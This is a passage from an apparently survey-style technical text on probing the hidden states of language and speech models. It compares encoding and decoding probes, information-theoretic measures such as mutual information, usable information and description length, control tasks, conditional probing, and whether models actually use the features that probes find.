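The decoding score depends on how well a probe can separate the feature from everything else. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the second coordinate would halve the R² for vowels, while adding any amount to the first would leave it at 1. The share of variance depends on the hidden state's total variance, including variance unrelated to the feature. If the first coordinate were ten times as large, the decoding score for vowels would stay the same, but their share would fall to 0.01%.

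### The encoding probe

Shen and colleagues built their encoding probe to measure such shares for several features at once. After fitting a ridge regression on all the feature sets together, they remove one set at a time and fit it again. With the FVU measured on test data, the contribution of a set S is

FVU(all sets except S) − FVU(all sets)

One of their main examples is wav2vec2, a model that processes speech in short frames. They compared the base model with one version fine-tuned to recognize speech and another to identify speakers. The features included the speaker's identity, the probability of each speech sound, and 25 acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness.

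Decoding probes on the base model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged equally over the categories. These accuracies can't show which feature is more prominent, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. The encoding probe measures both features on the same scale, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and its results put them in the opposite order. Removing the speech sounds raised the FVU more than removing the speaker did at every layer of the base model.

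The contrast was greatest in the speaker-identification model. In its top layers, a decoding probe could still recognise speech sounds well above the baseline of always guessing the most common one. But from about layer 7, removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs barely changed its FVU. In layers 9 to 12, all the feature sets together explained most of the variance, but removing speaker identity raised the FVU to nearly 1. Conversely, a decoding probe could identify speakers from the top layers of the speech-recognition model with above-baseline accuracy, although speaker identity contributed very little to those layers.

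If two feature sets contain the same information, removing either one doesn't worsen the prediction, so a small contribution can be misleading. Overlap can't explain the result for the speaker-identification model. Its FVU is near 1 without the speaker, so the speech sounds and acoustic measurements together account for almost none of the variance in those layers.

### Words and syntax in BERT

Overlap is a bigger problem for grammar. Many words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a decoding probe could identify nouns by recognising words. Shen and colleagues therefore predicted the hidden states of BERT, and of two of the speech models, from word features and syntactic features. The word features were fixed 100-dimensional word vectors. The syntactic features included the word's part of speech, its grammatical role and its depth in the sentence's syntax tree.

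In all three models, removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features raised the FVU, and removing the word vectors raised it more. The effects were largest in BERT. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what the words explain.

That conclusion depends on what the two sets contain. The syntactic set includes the word's position in the sentence. BERT adds a position vector to every token at the input, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax may come from position alone. The word vectors also don't fully identify the word. A linear classifier trained on them identified the part of speech only 63% of the time, so the part-of-speech labels may add information about the word that the vectors lack. Separating position from the other syntactic features and using one-hot codes for at least the common words would make the test stronger.

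The finding that words contribute more than syntax is also uncertain, because larger feature sets can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues reduced the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the vectors kept only 57% of their contribution in the base speech model. With 10 dimensions, they kept 29%. Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking different features and place more trust in comparisons of the same feature across models. Shuffling a feature set, which keeps the number of inputs the same, gave almost the same results as removing it, so the change in the number of inputs is not the problem.

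The researchers also note that ridge regression can miss non-linear relationships, that the results depend on which features they thought to include, and that all the speech came from audiobooks. Like a decoding probe, an encoding probe finds only associations, so it cannot show what a feature does in the model's computation.

### Variance and importance

A feature that explains little of the variance in a model's hidden states can matter as much to the model's output as one that explains a lot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly non-linear. It output both perfectly on new data, using a linear classification of the same hidden layer for each. The linear feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance, and the non-linear one only about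 5%.

Part of the difference came from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training the network on the hard feature first reduced the difference. Another part came from the fact that a non-linear feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

An encoding probe would rank the easy feature about ten times higher, although both have the same role in the network's task. Methods that use only the directions with the most variance can miss the hard feature entirely. In related experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to output whether a sum was odd or even, along with one to four easy features. With three or four easy features, the odd-or-even feature appeared only in the fifth or sixth principal component.

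## How a linear score relates to information

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information hidden states contain about a feature, but R² does not measure information as information theory defines it. R² can be 0 when the hidden states fully determine the feature, and it can rise from layer to layer while the amount of information stays the same.

### Entropy and mutual information

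The entropy of a target Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a token that is equally likely to be any of four has 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

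It puts no limit on how someone extracts Y from X.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for real hidden states, because the true probabilities are unknown. But any probe that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound. Its cross-entropy equals H(Y|X) plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is never negative. So

I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, estimated this bound for multilingual BERT. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on test data, so the hidden states contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A better probe can only bring the bound closer to the true value, so they advise using the most powerful probe available.

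### Why information can't grow with depth

The data processing inequality states that no calculation on R can add information about Y:

I(Y; f(R)) ≤ I(Y; R)

The proof is short. R determines f(R), so knowing both is the same as knowing R alone, and the information in R splits into two parts:

I(Y; R) = I(Y; f(R)) + I(Y; R | f(R))

The last term is what R adds for someone who already knows f(R). It can't be negative.

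Let S_ℓ be the hidden states at all positions after layer ℓ. In a language model with fixed weights, S₀ determines S₁, S₁ determines S₂, and so on. If the target depends on the hidden states only through the text, then

I(Y; S₀) ≥ I(Y; S₁) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; S_L)

A later layer can't add information that the full set of hidden states at an earlier layer lacks. If a probe that reads the full set scores better at the later layer, and the improvement isn't due to chance or overfitting, the later layer must have made the information more accessible.

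Most probes of language models, including He and Su's, read only one position at a time, and the inequality doesn't apply to a single position. Suppose a collection of reviews contains "not good" and "very good" equally often, and the target is whether the phrase is positive. The embedding of "good" is the same in both phrases, so by itself it contains no information about the target, although the full set of hidden states already contains 1 bit. Attention in the first layer can copy information from the previous word into the hidden state at "good", which then contains that bit too.

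A rising score at one position could therefore reflect new information, existing information that has become more accessible, or both. How much of the rise can come from new information depends on how soon a single hidden state contains everything about the text before it.

### One hidden state can identify the whole text

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never produces the same hidden state for two different sentences or positions. If so, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from the hidden states, and the hidden states contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language rather than about BERT.

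Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect ones. In eleven languages, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They assume that a BERT hidden state identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.23, although each probe was the best of 50 candidates. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data and conclude that future work should study how easy the information is to extract.

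Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved this assumption for the most common kind of language model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they show that a transformer that reads from left to right almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at their last token. The squared distance between two prompts' final hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. It is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, the layers can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy in the first token that differs. Random starting weights therefore have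 zero probability of giving the two prompts the same final hidden state, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that a finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't change this.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which required about 5 billion comparisons per test, and found none at any layer of the models they tried. The closest two hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

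The first few layers of a transformer are themselves a transformer, so the same argument applies after each layer. From layer 1 onwards, the hidden state at one position almost surely identifies all the text up to that position. It therefore contains all the information about the next token that the text does, so a graph of mutual information against depth would be flat. For the transformers that He and Su tested, the prediction residual falls after layer 1 because this information becomes more accessible to a linear probe, not because there is more of it. The theorem doesn't cover the two other designs they tested, RWKV and Mamba.

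The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but on a real computer some prompts must share a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 entries, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different hidden states. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than possible hidden states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the limit probably matters little for ordinary text of that length. The theorem also covers only hidden states that come from text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that normalisation, attention and other parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output if any vector is allowed as input.

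Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the input text from hidden states. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It requires the hidden states at every position and repeated access to the model. Recovering the text from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. A hidden state can therefore contain all of the information even if a linear probe can't extract it.

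### Converting R² to bits

In one special case, R² gives the mutual information exactly. A normally distributed (Gaussian) variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). If the target and the hidden state are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction is linear, and the uncertainty that remains is Gaussian with variance σ² × FVU. Subtracting one entropy from the other gives

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²) = −½ log₂ FVU

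| FVU | R² | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.32 |

If the target is Gaussian but the hidden state is not, the formula gives a lower bound on the information. A Gaussian variable has the highest entropy of all variables with the same variance, so the entropy of the probe's errors is at most ½ log₂(2πeσ² × FVU). The uncertainty about the target given the hidden state can't be greater than that.

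If the target isn't Gaussian, the formula can underestimate or overestimate the information. In the earlier example with four tokens, the hidden state determines the token, so it contains 2 bits of information about it. One numbering of the tokens gave an FVU of 0.84, which the formula converts to 0.13 bits. Numbering the tokens in order gave an FVU of 0, which the formula converts to infinitely many bits.

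On this scale, He and Su's law would mean that every layer adds the same number of bits, because FVU falls by the same factor at each layer. With GPT-1's decay ratio of 0.993, each layer would add 0.005 bits, or 0.056 bits over eleven steps. This constant gain would be a reason to measure progress by the logarithm of FVU rather than by R² if token indices were normally distributed. They are not, so these figures aren't even a reliable lower bound on the information.

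### One bit of information and an R² of zero

Exclusive or (XOR) is the simplest example of information that a linear probe misses. Suppose the hidden state consists of two fair random bits, a and b, and the target is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The last column shows the output of a neuron, n = max(0, a + b − 1).

| a | b | Target | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
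| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two bits determine the target, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the target's average is ½ whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true of b. Neither bit correlates with the target, so the best linear prediction is always ½ and R² is 0.

Suppose the next layer writes n to an unused dimension of the residual stream. The target equals a + b − 2n, so a linear probe makes no errors and R² is 1. The FVU falls from 1 to 0 in one layer, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

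### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that does change in this example. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f gives a probability distribution f[x] for the target after seeing x, and a distribution f[∅] without seeing anything. The uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

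H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

(Strictly, these are infima, since the best value may only be approached.) The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must include predictors that ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With linear classifiers, the XOR target has 0 bits of usable information without the extra neuron and 1 bit with it.

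Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the original text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Usable information also depends on direction, since Y may be easy to predict from X while X is hard to predict from Y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a highly non-linear encoding as a typical case of high total but low usable information.

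Xu and colleagues' abstract lists R² as a special case of usable information, but their proof gives R² multiplied by the target's total variance. The proof assumes that each predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution centred on a linear prediction, with a fixed variance of ½ in every direction. In the bracket example, the target had a variance of 2 and R² was 0.64, so the usable information is 1.28 natural-log units (nats). If we counted each bracket as two units, R² would stay the same but the usable information would rise to 5.12 nats. Within one dataset, the target's variance is the same for every layer, so R² and usable information rank the layers in the same order, though they can disagree when comparing different targets.

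The dependence on units disappears if the predictors' variance is also fitted. The lowest loss is then ½ log(2πeσ²) without the hidden state and ½ log(2πeσ² × FVU) with it, whatever the shape of the target's distribution. The difference is −½ log FVU, the same as the Gaussian formula. For the brackets, this is 0.74 bits in either unit. Even when the formula estimates mutual information poorly, it exactly measures the information that this family of predictors can use.

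The family's assumptions also affect how well it predicts without any input. A linear classifier that ignores its input can still match the overall frequencies of the categories, so its usable information can never exceed the mutual information. A Gaussian predictor is a bad model of token indices even without any input, and part of its improvement may come from correcting that bad starting point, which is how the four-token example could give an infinite result.

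Researchers can estimate usable information in practice, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries. For linear predictors with bounded weights and data, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples.

### Counting the cost of learning the probe

Usable information is defined by the best predictor, regardless of how much data it takes to find it. Two layers can therefore have the same usable information even if training a good probe takes a hundred examples for one and a million for the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that accounts for this difference.

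Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the extra bits he needs to obtain it.

In the online version of the method, they never send the probe. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full cost. Both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the second block. They then retrain on both blocks and continue. With K categories, t₁ labels in the first block and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total length is

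L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

In the variational version, Alice sends the probe's weights, and the bits used to send them count directly toward the total message length. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits.

As an example, take 1,000 labels with two equally common categories. At layer A, a probe is useless until it has seen 100 labels, after which each label costs 0.1 bits. At layer B, it is useless until it has seen 500, after which each costs 0.05 bits. The totals are

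A: 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits

B: 500 + 500 × 0.05 = 525 bits

Layer B ends with the better probe but has the longer code. With more than 7,700 labels, B would have the shorter code. Description length therefore depends on dataset size, so scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an older model based on recurrent networks, with about 950,000 training labels and 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they gave each word a random tag, which a probe can only memorise. The table shows the variational code length in thousands of bits.

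| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was over 60% longer because the probe needed a much larger set of weights to store them. The online code was also longer for the random tags, at 302 thousand bits compared with 173 thousand for the real tags. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random tags at layer 0, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

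Code length also distinguishes layers that accuracy can't. The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and layer 2 scored higher with a different random seed, but the code for layer 1 was consistently shorter. The larger drop in code length from layer 0 to layer 1 has a different cause, according to Voita and Titov. The word vectors at layer 0 lack context, so they contain less information about the tag, as in the "good" example.

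They used small neural networks as probes, but the online method works equally well with a linear probe. Comparing layers this way takes only a few extra fits and shows whether a layer's advantage depends on having a lot of training data.

### Circles, lengths and distances

Like XOR, some features of real networks are not linear functions of the hidden state. The best-known case is the circle of weekdays described in the first section. The best linear fit of the day's number had an FVU of 0.34, although the hidden state contains log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits about the day.

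If a hidden state represents the days of the week in order as evenly spaced points on a circle, a linear classifier with seven categories can identify every day, because each point lies farther out in its own direction than any other point. But no straight line separates Tuesday and Friday from the other five days. If the target is whether the day is one of those two, and all days are equally common, the best linear fit has an R² of only 0.04, even though the hidden state contains the full 0.86 bits of the target's entropy.

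Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles and similar ones for months. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into two independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible because they may vary independently, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle can't vary independently, since each restricts the other. Engels and colleagues still describe the circles as linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions. A linear map can find that subspace, but reading an answer from the position within it may require a non-linear step.

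The length of a vector can also encode a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Csordás and others of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running state. These networks encoded a token's position in concentric layers. In an idealised version, the state points in a random direction and its length equals the position. Each state is as likely as its opposite, which has the same length, so no coordinate correlates with the position and a linear probe has an R² of 0. But the sum of the squared coordinates is the square of the position, so it determines the position exactly.

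Most current transformers are less likely to encode a feature in the overall length of the hidden state, because they rescale the hidden state before each layer, which would remove the information before the layer could use it. A feature could still affect the length of one part of the hidden state relative to the rest.

A third kind of code involves two hidden states. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of relationships, such as "The ball is left of the plane", and tested whether the hidden states encode the resulting network of relations. Their probe applies a linear map B to the difference between the hidden states of two entities, h₁ and h₂, giving δ = B(h₁ − h₂). The length of δ predicts how far apart the entities are in the network, with directly related entities closest, and its direction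 predicts the type of relation, such as "left of" or "above".

The polar probe was trained on 30 structures per domain and tested on 50 new ones, in five domains that included family trees and metro maps. To keep it from relying on which words stood near each other, a list of all the entities in a fixed order was added to the end of each text, and the probe was applied to the hidden states there. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for distance and 0.50–0.70 for type. An ordinary linear baseline and the polar probe on an untrained model were both very close to chance in every domain.

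The paper's title calls this linear decoding, but only the map B is linear. The squared distance between the mapped states is

‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² = ‖Bh₁‖² + ‖Bh₂‖² − 2(Bh₁)·(Bh₂)

and its last term multiplies the two hidden states together. A linear probe can't do this even if it receives both hidden states as input, for the same reason that it can't compute XOR. The method also has limits of its own. Scores fell as the researchers added entities, and for the type of relation in metro maps and in descriptions of who helps or follows whom, two more entities reduced them by over half.

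### Do later layers read linearly?

One reply to all these examples is that a linear score measures the right thing, because the rest of the model reads hidden states linearly. The next layer can extract a linear feature in one step, while a non-linear feature would take more than one, as Elhage and colleagues argue in a passage quoted by Garg and colleagues. On this view, information that only a complicated probe can extract is not yet available to the model.

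The argument is most convincing at the last layer, where a linear classifier on the normalised final state has the same form as the model's readout. The prediction can therefore depend only on information about the next token that such a classifier can extract.

Earlier layers can do more than a linear probe. Each neuron reads linearly, but a layer has thousands of neurons and adds up their outputs. In the XOR example, one neuron was enough to turn an R² of 0 into 1 within a single layer. What the next layer can extract is therefore closer to what a small neural network with one hidden layer can extract. Attention goes beyond linear reading in another way. To decide how much position i should take from position j, an attention head computes a score

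(W_Q hᵢ)·(W_K hⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model has learned. This is a product of two hidden states, like the last term in the polar probe's distance. A head could therefore use closeness in the polar probe's subspace directly, although a linear probe wouldn't find it.

Garg and colleagues' results partly support the reply. The researchers extend their lower bound on the width to probes that add a constant and apply a non-linear function after the weighted sum. Such a probe is a single neuron, and it needs nearly the same width as a linear probe to recover many features at once. So if the next layer uses one neuron for each feature, linear accessibility is a good guide to what that layer can use. The bound doesn't limit what several neurons can do together over several layers.

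In experiments, how much information a linear probe misses depends on the feature. For places and dates, Gurnee and Tegmark's small neural networks did little better than their linear probes. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent weekdays and months as circles in their hidden states, and use the circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. They confirmed this by changing the circular part of the hidden states and observing the effect on the models' answers. A linear probe for the day's number would have understated information that the models use.

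The evidence from the polar probe is weaker. Adding the direction for a relation to the right answer's hidden state made Llama 3 8B more likely to give that answer, and subtracting it made the answer less likely, mostly in the middle layers. Larger errors in the probe's predicted relation type were also associated with lower scores for the right answer. Errors in distance were not, although distance is the part of the code that most clearly requires a non-linear probe.

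Researchers can check whether a linear score reflects what the model can use for their own target by fitting a second probe with one hidden layer, about as wide as the model's own MLP, and comparing the two held-out scores. If the scores are similar, as they are for places and dates, the linear score is probably close to what the next layer's MLP could extract from that position. If the second probe does much better, a low linear R² is weak evidence that the model can't use the information. For relations between two words, the second probe should also include products of the two hidden states, because attention can compute them.

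## What a high score leaves open

A high score on held-out text shows that a linear map can recover the target from the hidden states. It doesn't establish the stronger claims researchers usually want to make, such as that the model learned the feature in training or uses it to produce its output. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, or detected a different feature that tends to accompany the target. Even if the probe found the right feature, the rest of the model may not use it.

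### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Suppose a probe is trained to predict a word's part of speech. If the hidden states identify each word, the probe can memorise from its training labels that "the" is a determiner and "house" is usually a noun. Testing on held-out text doesn't reveal this memorisation, because most of the words also occur in the training text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for such memorisation. They assigned each English word one of the 45 usual part-of-speech tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of a word got the same tag, so "the" might be labelled an adverb throughout. The model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's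 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, the recurrent model that Voita and Titov also tested.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
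| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by over 20 on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. It also tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the non-linear probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name. Shrinking the probes barely reduced their accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, though it was the most popular way to restrain probes.

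Linear probes can also memorise a lot, including in regression. Suppose a model gave each of the 71,161 different tokens in Kalcher's Wikipedia sample an unrelated random vector of width 4,096, and token frequencies followed Zipf's law. If the target were a random number for each token, a linear probe could explain about 60% of its variance, even on new text, because it has enough weights to fit the common tokens closely and these dominate the score. An R² of 0.6 for a real property of words would therefore not be impressive without a control task.

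Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for the control task is one that only memorises, so a probe that does well on it has not necessarily memorised the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related doubt about whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

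Control accuracy depends both on the probe and on how easily the probe can identify words from the hidden states, so I would not treat it as a measure of the probe alone.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags. Probes on ELMo's second layer had lower part-of-speech accuracy than probes on the first, at 96.6%, but higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity. But accuracy on the random tags was 6 points lower on the second layer, so selectivity would have risen even if that layer represented parts of speech no better than the first. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes on the same hidden states. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it to put part-of-speech scores in context.

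### Shuffled labels and untrained models

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among all the tokens, so that the same word receives different labels in different places. This detects overfitting, since a probe can fit shuffled labels on its training data but cannot predict them on new data. However, it can't show whether a probe has memorised each word's label, because after shuffling a word has no consistent label to memorise.

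A useful shuffle therefore keeps the structure that the probe might exploit. In the publication-year example, the probe could identify documents that appeared in both the training and test sets. Giving each document a random year would expose this, because the probe would predict the random years well too.

Another baseline is the same model before training. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's output reached 96.3%, only 0.3 points below the score for ELMo's second layer, although selectivity was much lower, at 20.6. The word vectors came from the trained model, so this baseline tests only what training added to the layers above them.

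Untrained models can also match trained ones on explained variance. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M. As described earlier, these networks reconstruct a vector h from a small number of active features. In the version they mainly used,

z = TopK(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. With k = 32, most of their autoencoders explained 80–90% of the variance in the outputs of the model's attention and MLP parts. The share was about the same when they used Pythia-70M with its initial random weights.

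They attribute this to the text. Even an untrained model gives each token a fixed embedding, so common tokens produce many similar vectors, which an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct. To show that random vectors alone would not score so well, they calculate that an autoencoder could explain at most 6.35% of the variance of independent Gaussian noise. This limit is too low, because an autoencoder with one feature for each coordinate and sign could keep the 32 largest of the 512 entries, which hold about 32% of the variance. The comparison between the two models doesn't depend on this calculation and still shows that a high share of explained variance is not by itself evidence of learning.

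Some probe results do pass this test, such as He and Su's law, which appeared in Pythia-1B only during training.

### Did the probe detect a correlated feature?

A probe for parts of speech could succeed just by recognising words, so a high score does not show whether the hidden states contain anything about grammar beyond the word's identity.

Many studies subtract the score of a baseline, such as a probe on word vectors that ignore context. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can mislead. Hidden states might contain only information that the word alone doesn't determine, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on them would score worse than the baseline, even though the hidden states contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

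Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. With B for the baseline vector and h for the hidden state, the conditional score is

score of a probe on B and h together − score of a probe on B alone

Suppose the target is how long readers look at a word, in milliseconds. This time depends on whether the word is long and whether it is surprising in context, and the four combinations are equally common.

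| Word | In context | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Expected | 240 |
| Short | Surprising | 280 |
| Long | Expected | 320 |
| Long | Surprising | 360 |

The mean is 300 and the variance is 2,000, with 1,600 from word length and 400 from surprise. A probe that predicts from the word alone therefore has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 400 / 2,000 = 0.2.

Now suppose that layer A encodes only length and layer B only surprise. On its own, layer A has an FVU of 0.2 and layer B has an FVU of 0.8, so A looks far better. But a probe given only the word already has an FVU of 0.2. Adding layer A doesn't change this, because the word already determines the length, while adding layer B lowers the FVU to 0.

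Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and RoBERTa, using linear classifiers and measuring usable information in bits. For broad part-of-speech categories, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. The first layer still scored slightly higher, which is another reason not to treat the second layer's higher selectivity as evidence that it encodes grammar better.

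In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers under simple subtraction. The conditional scores showed that the information already available from the word accounted for most of the fading, while information from context lasted into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

Conditional probing controls only for the features that the researcher includes in the baseline, and only as far as the probe can use them. A linear probe on word vectors can't extract everything that depends on the word, so if a layer makes information about the word easier to extract, the conditional score can rise without any contribution from context. For common words, subtracting each word's average target before fitting would avoid this. The combined probe also has more weights than the baseline probe, so the comparison needs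 held-out data.

The current token is the obvious baseline for next-token probes. Conditioning He and Su's regression on it would show how much of the improvement with depth is not explained by common word pairs. Shen and colleagues' encoding probe also addresses correlated features, but it measures how much those features contribute to the hidden states rather than to the target.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

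Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders are also a recent example of a high score without a matching effect on the model. The autoencoders explained an exceptionally high share of the variance in the query and key vectors, which determine the positions an attention head attends to. Solinsky and Pakhomov then examined a head that carries information to the end of the sentence about whether the subject is plural. They removed each of 1,024 features from its query vector in turn, and 11.04% of the removals weakened the link between plural noun and plural verb by more than half. Removing random vectors instead did so 11.62% of the time.

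Other features did have the expected effect. The researchers compared pairs of sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", and replaced a feature's value in the plural sentence with its value in the singular one. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing a single feature of the embeddings moved the model's preference for singular verbs 56% of the way to its level in the singular sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing one feature moved it 46% of the way.

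Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a model normally uses a feature. Raising one feature at the end of a sentence like "The man that the dog sees" made Pythia-70M strongly favour plural verbs. But in unaltered text, the feature's value depended on the number of the nearer noun, "dog", although the next verb has to agree with "man". Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model does not use the feature for this kind of agreement, so they also check whether a feature takes clearly different values in the situations where the model is supposed to use it.

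Probe scores and interventions sometimes agree. Lee and colleagues cite work on sentiment and toxic language in which probe performance and the effect of steering (adding a chosen direction to the hidden states) both peaked in the middle layers. They also describe a proof that measuring a concept with a linear probe and changing it by steering rely on the same structure, but the proof applies only to the last layer. In the rhyming experiments, however, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme even in models where patching that position had almost no effect.

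### Features that the task doesn't need

Models can encode features that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They trained the other on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then used small neural networks to probe both versions for tense, with new sentences in the past and present.

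For one type of encoder, the probe predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy when the encoder had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for predicting whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors. With random initial vectors, the accuracies for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal.

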